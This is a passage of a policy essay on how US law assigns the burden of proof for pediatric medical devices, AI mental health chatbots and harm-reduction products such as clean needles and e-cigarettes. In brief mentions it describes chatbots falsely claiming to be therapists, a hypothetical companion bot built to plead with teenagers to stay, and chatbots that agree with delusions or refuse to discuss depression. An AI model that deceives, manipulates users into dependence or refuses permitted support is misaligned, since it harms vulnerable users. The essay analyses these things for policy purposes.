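The Pediatric Medical Device Safety and Improvement Act of 2007 requires much less of companies than the drug laws do. Under the U.S. Code's *Pediatric uses of devices*, an applicant for device approval must describe any groups of children who have the condition the device is meant to address and say how many there are, but only "if readily available". The applicant doesn't have to test the device in any of these groups. The FDA reports to Congress each year on the devices it has approved for pediatric use. This light burden of production can show where children lack devices, but it doesn't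 oblige anyone to supply them.

The reports can also make the record look better than it is, because device law counts everyone under 22 as pediatric. In fiscal 2017 the FDA approved 18 devices for pediatric patients, the most in ten years and 27% of that year's total. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, noted that close to 40% of these were for patients aged 18 or older.

FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption* describes a separate route for devices that treat or diagnose conditions affecting no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States. The maker doesn't have to prove that the device is effective, but must show that it poses no unreasonable or significant risk and that its "probable benefit" outweighs the risk of injury or illness, taking into account the alternatives patients already have.

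A company that uses this route generally can't make a profit. In 2007, Congress made an exception for devices intended for children. Companies can sell these for profit, up to an annual number of units that the FDA sets for each device. In return, an outside committee reviews the devices every year. The exception combines a lighter burden of proof with a financial reward, and the limit on sales keeps the number of children exposed to a less proven device small.

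The lower test is reasonable because there may be too few patients for a large trial, and they may have no good alternative. An AI tool for children with a rare disorder that prevents speech might deserve similar treatment. Pip wouldn't, because there are enough lonely teenagers for its developer to recruit 2,000 of them. It would be a mistake to excuse a mass-market product from proof just because nobody has studied it yet.

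### Extending adult data to children

Developers don't always have to start again with children. The 2007 law allows adult data to support a device's effectiveness in children if the condition and the device's effects are similar enough. FDA's *Leveraging Existing Clinical Data for Extrapolation to Pediatric Uses of Medical Devices* (2016) turns this into a series of questions, which a company answers once for effectiveness and again for safety:

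1. Does the condition occur in children? If it doesn't, the adult data are irrelevant.
2. Do the adult studies measure an outcome that matters in children, or one that reliably predicts it? If they don't, the company can't use them.
3. Could any difference between adults and children change the result? The FDA considers where a device sits in the body and for how long, changes to the device itself, traits peculiar to children such as growth, the course of the disease, and anything else that might matter.
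4. Are the adult data good enough, and what has to fill the gap? If the data are strong and there are no important differences, they can stand in for a pediatric study (full extrapolation). If there are differences, the company may be able to combine adult results with new results from children in a statistical model (partial extrapolation). If no model can account for the differences, the adult data don't help.

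One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a gel that seals air leaks after lung surgery. It works the same way on small leaks and large ones, so adult data could show that it works in children. But the gel might cause tissues to stick together, and children are more likely to need another operation later, so the company would need a separate safety study. In another example, a device for damaged joints helps adults but could injure children whose bones are still growing.

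Partial extrapolation works by "borrowing strength" from adult results. In a simplified version, the estimate for children is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × (children's result) + (1 − *w*) × (adults' result), where *w* = *D*² / (*D*² + *E*²)

Here *E* is the standard error of the children's study, a measure of chance error, and *D* is how far the true effect in children is likely to differ from the effect in adults. Suppose a device improves adults' scores by 10 points, and a small study in children finds an improvement of 6 points with a standard error of 3. If *D* is also 3, the two results get equal weight and the estimate is 8. If *D* is only 1, the children's results get a tenth of the weight and the estimate is 9.6. A larger pediatric study would shrink *E* and give the children's results more weight.

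The FDA's models estimate *D* partly from the data, and borrow less if children respond differently. But one adult study and one small pediatric study provide little data, so the estimate depends heavily on what the company and the agency assume beforehand. They should state that assumption openly, because it can determine whether the device passes.

The FDA used partial extrapolation for replacement heart valves. Children outgrow their valves and need further operations, but the agency judged that valve size, rather than age itself, explained most of the difference in effectiveness, and there were plenty of adult data on size. It agreed that 15 pediatric patients for each valve size and position in the heart could be enough when combined with the adult results. Alone, 15 patients without a serious complication would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of such complications was below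 about 18%, so the FDA also recommended a study after approval.

If Pip's developer had a good trial in lonely 30-year-olds, the same questions would help identify the missing evidence. Teenagers get lonely too, and the same questionnaire could probably measure it, so the adult results might reduce the number of teenagers needed to test whether Pip relieves loneliness. But the adult trial wouldn't measure whether talking to a chatbot hinders someone who is still learning to make friends. As with growing bone, only a study of young people could fill that gap.

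The FDA's guidance doesn't cover devices that reach the market through a 510(k), a route in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Nearly all AI devices take that route.

### How many AI devices have labels for children

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined all 952 devices on the FDA's AI list in November 2024. A language model extracted the statement of what each device was for, and people checked the results. Only 42 devices (4.4%) had a label that specifically included any age from 0 to 17, and five of these were exclusively for children. Another 102 had a general label such as "all ages", and 565 had no age information. The FDA has since authorized several hundred more AI devices, so these figures may be somewhat out of date.

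An earlier study of 876 devices found that a higher share, about 17%, had pediatric labels, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children*. The share was probably higher mainly because the study counted general labels, since adding the 102 "all ages" devices to the newer study's 42 raises its share to 15%. But a label doesn't show that anyone tested the device in children. Of the earlier study's 149 devices with pediatric labels, 28 had validation data that included children, 22 had data only from adults, and there was no information on the other 99, according to the review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*.

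A device can perform much worse in children than in adults. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the Label* (2026) cites an AI system for assessing thyroid nodules whose specificity in children was 36%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 64 of every 100 children with harmless nodules. The review also describes a 2022 warning from American radiologists that AI tools trained on adults could give important findings in children too low a priority and delay their care.

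Device makers may have a reason to keep their labels vague, because a company that makes a precise claim about children seems to face more work than one that makes a general one. Federal labeling rules for drugs address children, but those for devices contain no instructions about age. Zapotoczny and colleagues found a registered clinical trial for six of the 42 devices labeled for specific pediatric ages and for none of the 102 with general labels. The FDA took a median of 162 days to review the first group and 107 days to review the second. General labels may not explain the faster reviews, though, because 91% of the devices with them were in radiology, where reviews are usually quicker.

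Zapotoczny and colleagues would require or strongly encourage makers of "all ages" devices to report their performance in children or justify not doing so. They also warn that demanding more evidence for children raises costs and may discourage companies from making pediatric devices, leaving doctors to use adult ones. They therefore want public investment in shared pediatric data. Such data can be hard to gather; one research team had to draw on 16 years of newborn care to assemble about 20,000 chest X-rays for a single AI model.

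### Which experiments on children the law covers

Someone who wants to produce evidence about children must also follow rules on research. The main federal ones are in Subpart D of 45 CFR 46, part of the US regulations on research with people. They sort studies by risk, and an ethics board decides which category applies:

| Risk and benefit to the child | When the study may go ahead |
| --- | --- |
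| No more than minimal risk | With the usual safeguards |
| More than minimal risk, but a prospect of direct benefit | If the benefit justifies the risk and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives |
| A minor increase over minimal risk, with no direct benefit | If it is likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition the child has |
| Any other study | If it addresses a serious problem for children's health or welfare and the federal health secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public |

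A parent normally has to give permission, and a child who is old enough has to agree. Both parents usually have to give permission for the last two categories. Minimal risk means risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations.

These rules would probably allow a trial of Pip, since lonely teenagers might benefit from it directly. They would make it much harder to test whether a version designed to be clingy causes dependence, because that would expose teenagers to a risk with no benefit to them. A researcher could also argue that talking to a chatbot meets the definition of minimal risk, because so many teenagers already confide in chatbots that it is part of daily life. If ethics boards accepted this, a product could count as low-risk just because it was popular.

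Subpart D applies to research that the US Department of Health and Human Services conducts or funds. The FDA has similar rules for clinical studies of products it regulates, whoever pays for them. Many universities apply federal standards to all their research, and Maryland requires all research on people in the state to follow the federal regulations. But the federal rules usually don't cover a company that experiments on its users with its own money, if the FDA doesn't regulate the product. The company can also argue that a test to improve its product isn't research, because the regulations define research as work meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

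In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this changed the emotions in their own posts. Researchers at Cornell University worked on the study, but Cornell's ethics board decided that its review rules didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

Pip's developer could therefore give 50,000 teenagers a version that pleads with them to stay, give another 50,000 the ordinary version, and compare how long they spend talking. In most states no research rule would require an ethics board to review the test or a parent to permit it, although consumer protection law might still apply. A professor with a federal grant who wanted to learn whether Pip makes teenagers less lonely would need the board's approval and, unless the board waived it, a parent's permission. The rules are therefore stricter for the professor's study, which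 is the one whose results the public would see. Legislators could close this gap by requiring independent review and published results for any experiment that deliberately changes how a chatbot treats minors, whoever pays for it.

### Why a strict rule can leave children with less evidence

Before 1997, a company could meet the burden of proof for adults and leave children off the label, knowing that doctors would prescribe the drug to them anyway. A chatbot developer can do something similar by stating in its terms of service that users must be at least 18. If a law required proof of benefit for minors and did nothing else, many developers would probably add that line and skip the study. Teenagers would keep signing up, and developers would have a new reason to avoid finding out how many did.

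The Pediatric Research Equity Act closes most of this loophole for drugs. A company can't escape the duty to study children just by seeking approval for adults. It can get a waiver if the drug offers no meaningful advantage over existing treatments for children and a substantial number of children are unlikely to use it. An AI law could likewise base the duty to study minors on how many of them actually use a product. Regulators would need independent surveys to estimate that number, because a developer might avoid checking its users' ages to escape the duty.

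A mandate of this kind works best on companies with adult customers, since their adult sales can pay for the research. It is harder on a start-up that builds a chatbot only for children, because the start-up has no other income, even though its design may be safer. If it can't afford a trial and closes, children may be left with chatbots made for adults. A government that wants a strict standard for children's products therefore has to help small developers meet it, for example by running public trials any of them can join or by paying for results they agree to publish.

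## Medical device rules and AI mental health chatbots

US device law depends on a product's intended use, which is largely the purpose its maker claims for it. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression therefore has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot for something else doesn't, even if far more depressed people use it.

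Many people use chatbots for mental health even when the chatbots' makers make no such claim. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which up to one in five American adolescents and young adults had sought mental health advice from generative AI, which composes its own replies.

### How a maker's claims decide its burden

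Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded from this definition software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to disease. A chatbot that treats depression would probably need a "de novo" request, the route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. Its maker would have to supply its own evidence because it couldn't point to a similar chatbot already on the market.

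The FDA also doesn't apply its device rules to many products. Under its general wellness policy, updated in January 2026, it doesn't check whether low-risk products for goals such as relaxation meet those rules. For other products, the FDA has the power to enforce the rules but chooses not to, so their makers don't have to apply for review or register with the agency (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

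| What the company sells | How the FDA treats it | Evidence needed before sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot that treats depression | Medical device | Safety and effectiveness |
| An app that helps people with diagnosed depression practice coping skills | Possibly a device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules | None |
| A low-risk chatbot for managing everyday stress | General wellness product | None |
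| A general-purpose chatbot with no health claim | Not a device | None |

Pip, the hypothetical companion chatbot for teenagers, would probably need no evidence either, because loneliness isn't a disease. The same software would become a medical device if its developer advertised it as a treatment for teenage depression. The FDA might doubt that a chatbot for lonely 14-year-olds is low-risk, but without a medical purpose, Pip would be outside the agency's authority however dangerous it was.

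Intended use is even harder to apply when users write the claims. *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* (Palmer and Schwan, 2025) reports that in January 2024, Character.AI hosted 475 chatbots with words such as "therapist" or "psychologist" in their descriptions. One, called "Psychologist", had received more than 18 million messages since November 2023. The FDA can also infer intent from a product's design and the way a company sells it, so it might argue that a platform promoting such a character intends it as therapy. That would be harder to prove than a case against a company that advertised a cure.

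### Why companies avoid medical claims

Suppose a trial and an FDA application would cost Pip's developer $8 million. The developer has to spend that money if it promises to treat depression, and the FDA may still refuse the application. If it promises only that users will "feel less alone", it can launch Pip immediately and reach the same teenagers. A medical claim is worth the cost mainly if doctors will then prescribe Pip or insurers will pay for it.

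The policy can also discourage research. If Pip's developer ran a trial, found that depression scores fell and advertised the result, the advertisement would be a medical claim. A company that wants to stay in the wellness category therefore has a reason not to study depression, even if it thinks its product helps. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because no company wants to be the guinea pig.

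Woebot Health is the best-known company to have pursued FDA authorization for a mental health chatbot. Its chatbot taught techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought, and its staff wrote the replies in advance. In 2021 the FDA gave a version for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which offers a company faster review but doesn't let it sell the product as a treatment. Woebot closed its app on June 30, 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization. She also said AI was moving faster than the regulators.

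This is one founder's explanation, and free general-purpose chatbots must also have made it harder for Woebot to attract customers. Nor does it show that the FDA asked for too much, since a company that can't afford to prove a treatment works may not have one that does. But the rules put the heavier burden on the more cautious product. Even the version of Woebot tested with a language model screened every message and took answers from Woebot's own library where it could, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. Users who lost Woebot could turn to ChatGPT, whose maker had never had to prove anything about its effect on depression.

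### What the Therabot trial found

The first randomized trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot appeared in the journal NEJM AI in March 2025. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot their own group had built by training language models on cognitive behavioral therapy dialogues written by experts. They recruited 210 US adults who had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder.

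The researchers randomly gave 106 people access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted its users to talk to it every day. They could then use it as they liked for another four weeks, while the people on the waiting list still had no access. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group:

| Average fall in symptom score | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
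| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Generalized anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Eating disorder risk | 9.8 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

Each condition has its own scale, so the rows aren't comparable. Therabot's advantage at four weeks was 3.5 points on the 0-to-27 depression scale, which is a substantial benefit. Participants also rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a therapist.

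*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) points out, however, that clinicians read all of Therabot's messages. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example when it gave medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users, and at the same rate a chatbot with a million users would need more than 260,000. Because staff intervened, the trial can't show how safe Therabot would be without them.

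The trial also provides little evidence about the people who most worry legislators. The researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, and enrolled no children. Eight weeks is too short to show whether people come to depend on a chatbot. The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. Even if none of the 106 users had suffered a particular serious harm, the true rate could still have been almost 3%.

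### What a waiting list can prove

People often seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve whatever they do. In the Therabot trial, depression scores fell by 2.6 points in four weeks among people on the waiting list, over 40% of the 6.1-point fall in the Therabot group. Without a comparison group, the whole 6.1 points would have looked like an effect of the chatbot.

Comparing Therabot with a waiting list can't show why the Therabot group did better. People in that group knew they were getting a new treatment, received daily prompts and rated their own symptoms, so hope and attention could explain some of the difference. Being on a waiting list may also make people worse off, perhaps because they put off seeking other help. In 2014 Toshi Furukawa and colleagues compared trials of psychotherapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who received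 no treatment. If being on the waiting list made people worse off in the Therabot trial, the trial exaggerated Therabot's benefit.

Comparing an app with a sham treatment is a stricter test. The makers of Rejoyn, a prescription app that combines a memory exercise with short therapy lessons, tested it against a sham app in 386 adults who were already taking antidepressants. In the main analysis, depression scores fell by about 9 points on a 60-point scale with Rejoyn and 7 with the sham. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The FDA still cleared Rejoyn in 2024, which suggests that a low-risk device can reach the market on weaker evidence than a new drug usually needs.

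Another option is to compare a chatbot with simpler self-help. Researchers at Limbic, a British company that makes AI tools for therapy, randomly assigned 540 adults to either an app with generative AI or a digital CBT workbook. People used the app much more than the workbook, but after six weeks both groups had improved about equally. This matters for regulators because a company could easily present heavy use as a sign of benefit.

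The research is still thin. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of generative AI chatbots built for mental health. Few had much human oversight or tracked harm systematically, and the documented failures included chatbots missing suicidal thoughts.

The right comparison group depends on what the company claims. A waiting list is adequate if the company claims only that its chatbot is better than waiting for care, but a company that claims its chatbot can replace a therapist should test it against one. A trial that compared Pip only with a waiting list couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of getting something new. Pip's developer could add a third group of teenagers who get a journaling app and the same number of reminders.

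### What the FDA has authorized

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health. Its list of AI devices then had 1,614 entries. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker published by an app company, Moen (2026) found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them. The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public summaries for AI terms. But a spokesperson for the US health department also told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorized any generative AI device for any condition.

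In 2025 the FDA cleared a device from the company UpDoc that uses a voice agent to talk to patients, although the AI has only a limited role, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes* by the consultancy Innolitics. The FDA has also authorized some mental health apps that don't hold conversations. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for symptoms of schizophrenia such as loss of motivation.

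An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. The agency asked it to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and then riskier variations, such as selling it without a prescription or offering it to children. Experts at the meeting also worried about the unregulated chatbots people were already using. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that some falsely claim to be therapists. The FDA has since listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among its planned work.

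### Testing a chatbot like a doctor

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices of all kinds. It gives the clearest picture of what the agency might ask for, though it is not a rule or a draft rule. Under the paper's approach, a device's risk depends on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes two complications that matter for therapy chatbots: patients may be less able than doctors to spot a bad answer, and a chatbot that starts by giving general information may become more directive as a conversation goes on.

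Nobody can test every possible conversation, so the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach modeled on how doctors qualify. The first step would be a set of benchmarks, similar to an exam, covering clinical knowledge, communication and safe behavior. The company would then have to confirm the device's performance in conditions closer to real care. It could run the device on past patients' messages, run it alongside clinicians without affecting treatment, or carry out a full clinical study, though the FDA doesn't think a full study would always be necessary.

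A therapy chatbot should usually be tested for its effect on users, because a benchmark can show whether it recognizes a suicidal message but not whether its users are less depressed two months later. Medical exams can be fairly narrow because a new doctor has also spent years treating patients under supervision and can lose their license for bad conduct. A language model that passes the same exam may still fail in ways that no examiner would think to test in a person, such as agreeing with a delusion after 300 messages.

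The FDA also suggests comparing many devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The choice could determine whether a device passes. If a panel handled 95% of test cases correctly and the median clinician handled 80%, a chatbot that handled 85% would pass only against the median clinician. Neither comparison shows whether someone who can't see a clinician would be better off with the chatbot.

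The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, is doubtful. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz points out that the agency has offered this trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also thinks the competency approach largely renames the testing that device makers already do.

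The FDA received hundreds of comments by the October deadline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two measures of risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and other health care providers want developers to answer for their products' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is a good reason to make developers produce the evidence, though clinicians will often be the first to notice when a patient gets worse.

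### Reaching patients before authorization

One FDA program already makes the trade that Lenz doubts. Under the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, announced in December 2025, a company can offer some patients a device the FDA has not authorized while it collects evidence. The pilot covers depression and anxiety, among other conditions, and is tied to a new payment scheme in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

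By late August 2026 the FDA had chosen four companies, two of them for mental health. Limbic's Unpacked is an AI voice agent that delivers 20-minute CBT sessions by phone, with clinicians overseeing it. SonderMind plans an app that adults with moderate depression or anxiety would use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reported that people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder should not use SonderMind's app.

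FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out what a company may need to provide:

- **Before patients use the device:** data showing that it is adequately safe and works as designed, and grounds for a "reasonable expectation" that it could help patients.
- **While they use it:** a plan for limiting risks and collecting data on results, with regular reports of harm and new risks, perhaps every six months.
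- **Afterwards:** an application for authorization that uses the data, on a timeline the company discusses with the FDA.

The pilot therefore lowers the standard of proof at launch without removing the burden. It is small, with room for about ten companies in each of four areas, and devices must support clinician-supervised treatment. Participating companies must provide far more evidence than makers of wellness apps. The FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether the devices work.

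There are two reasons to worry about the quality of this evidence. The FDA's list of useful information includes performance goals and a statistical plan but no comparison group. Without one, a company may count ordinary recovery as a benefit of its chatbot. The Therabot study avoided this problem by comparing users with people on a waiting list. The agency also hasn't set a common deadline for applications, and the history of accelerated drug approval suggests that companies finish their studies more slowly once they have customers.

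The FDA accepts only devices without "potential for serious risk" into its pilot, but Therabot's staff had to step in so often that it is hard to be sure any chatbot for depressed people meets that test. Companies may also ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* reports that health care providers must obtain "enhanced consent" from patients, which gives them some protection. But the FDA should keep independent ethics review, because the pilot tests unproven treatments on depressed people, many of them elderly.

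### Should general chatbots be tested like devices?

The pilot does not address general-purpose chatbots, whose makers have no reason to join. Bockting and colleagues argue that regulators should treat products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as high-risk, like medical devices, and have them evaluated for harm to public health before release. They also want independent trials of chatbots already in wide use, and a public register where users, relatives and health professionals can report harm.

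Their proposal would fix the main flaw in the intended-use test, which lets a company escape the burden of proof by keeping quiet about how customers use its product. A depressed person faces the same danger from bad advice whether or not the maker calls the chatbot a therapist. The proposal would also end the unfair advantage that general chatbots have over products like Woebot.

The objection is that many people would lose help they already rely on. Palmer and Schwan cite an analysis in which about 52% of US counties had no mental health provider. They argue that the promise of these tools is easier access rather than better therapy, and that people already engage in "digital self-medication", which regulation won't stop determined users from doing. Someone who lost access to a well-known chatbot might switch to an obscure one with fewer safeguards.

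A strict rule could remove this help even if it left the chatbots on sale. A developer's cheapest way to avoid proving that its chatbot is safe for depressed users would be to make it refuse to talk about depression. A man who wrote at 2 a.m. that he couldn't stop crying would get only a hotline number. Some people would call it, but others would stop asking for help.

However, the objection shows only that people use chatbots for support, not that the support helps them. Doctors prescribed hundreds of ineffective drugs before the FDA reviewed them in the 1960s, and many patients were presumably grateful for them. Whether a general chatbot is better than nothing also depends on what its users would otherwise do.

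Palmer and Schwan still want some oversight, and they propose voluntary certification for tools sold without a prescription, along with continuous monitoring and independent audits. Certification would help users who look for it, but a company that expected to fail wouldn't apply. Most people who confide in a general chatbot also never set out to choose a mental health product.

A better approach would keep existing general chatbots available and make their developers produce evidence by a deadline. This duty should depend on how many people use a chatbot for mental health, whatever its maker claims. Regulators could require developers to fund independent trials that compare the ordinary chatbot with a safer version, such as one that flatters users less and encourages them to contact other people. Nobody would have to lose access during such a trial, and the developer could make the tested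 change straight away. Premarket proof would still make sense for a new chatbot sold as a treatment, because nobody depends on it yet and its maker is asking patients to trust a medical claim.

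## Harm reduction: comparing a product with what people would use instead

Harm reduction aims to make a risky behavior that already occurs less dangerous rather than to end it, so it judges a product against what people would otherwise do. Supporters of a ban often compare the product with abstinence. A chatbot that gives mediocre advice may help a depressed man who would otherwise have talked to nobody, but hurt one who would otherwise have called his sister.

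Suppose a year of injecting drugs carries 100 units of risk with shared needles and 60 with clean ones. Clean needles then reduce the risk by 40 units for someone who would otherwise share, though injecting with them is still more dangerous than abstaining. Assuming the supply of clean needles doesn't lead anyone to start injecting, a city that refuses to provide them lowers total risk more than one that provides them only if the refusal leads more than 40% of users to stop injecting. Harm reduction therefore shifts the burden of proof towards people who favor a ban, who should have evidence that this many users would stop.

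A government can compare a product with what people would use instead and still leave the burden of proof on the supplier. The United States did this with both clean needles and e-cigarettes.

### Needle exchange and the demand for proof

In 1981, when doctors first observed AIDS among people who inject drugs, almost all US states banned possessing or distributing syringes for injecting illegal drugs (Bramson, Des Jarlais and colleagues, 2015, *State laws, syringe exchange, and HIV among persons who inject drugs*). Clean needles were scarce, so people shared needles, which spread HIV. Needle exchanges collect used needles and hand out clean ones for free.

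Opponents of needle exchanges feared that free needles would encourage drug use, and in 1988 Congress barred federal funding for the exchanges. By the late 1990s the health secretary could lift the ban, but only after finding that exchanges prevented HIV infection and did not encourage illegal drug use. This put the burden of proof on supporters. Cities, states and charities could still pay for exchanges, so researchers had some to study.

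In New Haven, Connecticut, Edward Kaplan and Robert Heimer tested returned needles for HIV and estimated that the city's needle exchange had cut new infections among its clients by about a third. Susan Hurley and colleagues (1997) compared 81 cities around the world. The share of drug injectors with HIV fell by 5.8% a year in the 29 cities with exchanges and rose by 5.9% a year in the 52 without. The exchanges probably don't account for the whole difference, because cities that opened them may also have done more about HIV in other ways.

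Opponents of needle exchanges pointed to a Montreal study in which people who used an exchange were more likely to become infected than people who didn't. One of the study's researchers replied that Canadians could buy needles at pharmacies, so the exchange attracted those already at the highest risk. Studies of heavy chatbot users have the same problem, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

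Researchers also tested the fear that needle exchanges would increase drug use. An exchange opened in San Francisco between 1986 and 1992. Over those years, the typical injector went from 1.9 injections a day to 0.7, and the share of injectors who had recently started fell. A later trial in Anchorage, Alaska, randomly assigned people to an exchange or to training in how to buy needles at pharmacies, and found no sign that the exchange led people to inject more.

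A US National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1995 that needle exchanges can prevent the spread of HIV and "do not increase the use of illegal drugs", as New Scientist (1995) reported. In 1998 the health secretary, Donna Shalala, accepted that exchanges met both conditions for lifting the funding ban, but the government kept it. Peter Lurie, a doctor at the consumer group Public Citizen, called the decision politically motivated.

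Lurie and Ernest Drucker had already tried to measure the harm caused by waiting in *An opportunity lost* (1997). They estimated that the United States could have prevented between 4,394 and 9,666 HIV infections if it had adopted exchanges in 1987, according to The Lancet's *Needle-exchange programmes in the USA*. They got the lower figure by assuming that exchanges cut new infections by 15%, and the higher one by assuming 33%, which is close to the New Haven estimate. Lurie was campaigning for exchanges, but even the lower estimate is in the thousands.

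Asking for evidence was reasonable in 1988, when hardly anyone had measured how needle exchanges affected drug use. Refusing to fund exchanges until the evidence came in was harder to justify, because people were catching a fatal disease in the meantime. By 1998 supporters had met the burden of proof and were still refused funding, so the conditions no longer worked as a burden of proof.

Later evidence is more mixed. Analisa Packham (2022) found that syringe exchanges that opened during the opioid epidemic reduced HIV diagnoses by up to 18% but seemed to increase opioid deaths. Fentanyl was spreading through the drug supply at the same time, so the increase is hard to attribute to the exchanges. Still, the finding is a good reason to keep collecting data after a program's first evaluation is favorable.

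### E-cigarettes under two rules

An e-cigarette heats a liquid that usually contains nicotine. It burns no tobacco, so it is much less harmful than a cigarette, but it is more harmful than using neither. Whether e-cigarettes improve public health depends on how many smokers switch to them and how many nonsmokers start using them.

US law requires this comparison for new tobacco products, a category that includes e-cigarettes. The FDA must reject a new product unless the company shows that selling it "would be appropriate for the protection of the public health". According to Perry, Wesneski and Chapla, in *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds that FDA's Denial of Applications to Market Flavored*, the agency considers the risks and benefits to the whole population. A company therefore has to provide evidence about people who cannot legally buy its product, such as 15-year-olds.

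In 2021 the FDA denied more than a million applications for flavored e-cigarettes, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). The agency reasoned that sweet flavors attract young people, so a sweet-flavored e-cigarette has to help adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavored one does. A federal appeals court overturned the FDA's denials of two companies' applications and called the agency's approach a "surprise switcheroo", because the FDA had seemed to require less in its earlier guidance.

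The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in April 2025, holding in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the Court told the appeals court to reconsider whether the agency's alleged error, ignoring the companies' plans to keep their marketing away from minors, had been harmless.

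Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that the FDA had reasonably been flexible about the forms of evidence it would accept while keeping to its legal duty (Howe, 2025, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). A chatbot regulator could do the same by fixing what a developer must prove and leaving the choice of study open. But it should announce early what the chatbot must be compared with, so that a developer doesn't waste money testing it against a waiting list when the regulator wants a comparison with a safer chatbot.

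The FDA has since relaxed its demands. In May 2026 it authorized four e-cigarettes made by Glas, including its first fruit-flavored ones. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that smokers who tried Glas vapes in a three-month study were much more likely to switch completely, but the mango and blueberry flavors did not do significantly better than tobacco flavor. An FDA memo explained that Glas didn't need to show any extra benefit for adults because each user has to unlock the device and the agency expected few young people to take it up.

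This reasoning is sound if the lock works, because a flavor that attracts no children needs less benefit to justify it. But a pediatrician quoted in ABC News' *How parents can talk to their kids about vaping* (2026) said that most teenagers get vapes from friends, older peers or online sellers. An older friend who supplies a vape might also be able to unlock it.

Britain treats vapes as consumer products, as Buss, Kock and colleagues (2026) note in *Trends in vaping in England*. Companies must notify a regulator and meet product standards, such as a limit of 20 milligrams of nicotine per milliliter, and shops may not sell to anyone under 18. Companies do not have to prove that a vape benefits public health before selling it.

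The British government changes the standards when problems appear. It banned disposable vapes in June 2025, and the Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 lets it restrict flavors, packaging and promotion, according to ASH's *A toolkit for implementing youth vaping prevention initiatives* (2026). From January 1, 2027, the same act bans tobacco sales to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, according to Xinhua's *Smoking rate in Britain falls to record low* (2026). Britain will therefore treat cigarettes more harshly than vapes, which is consistent with harm reduction.

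### What happened in each country

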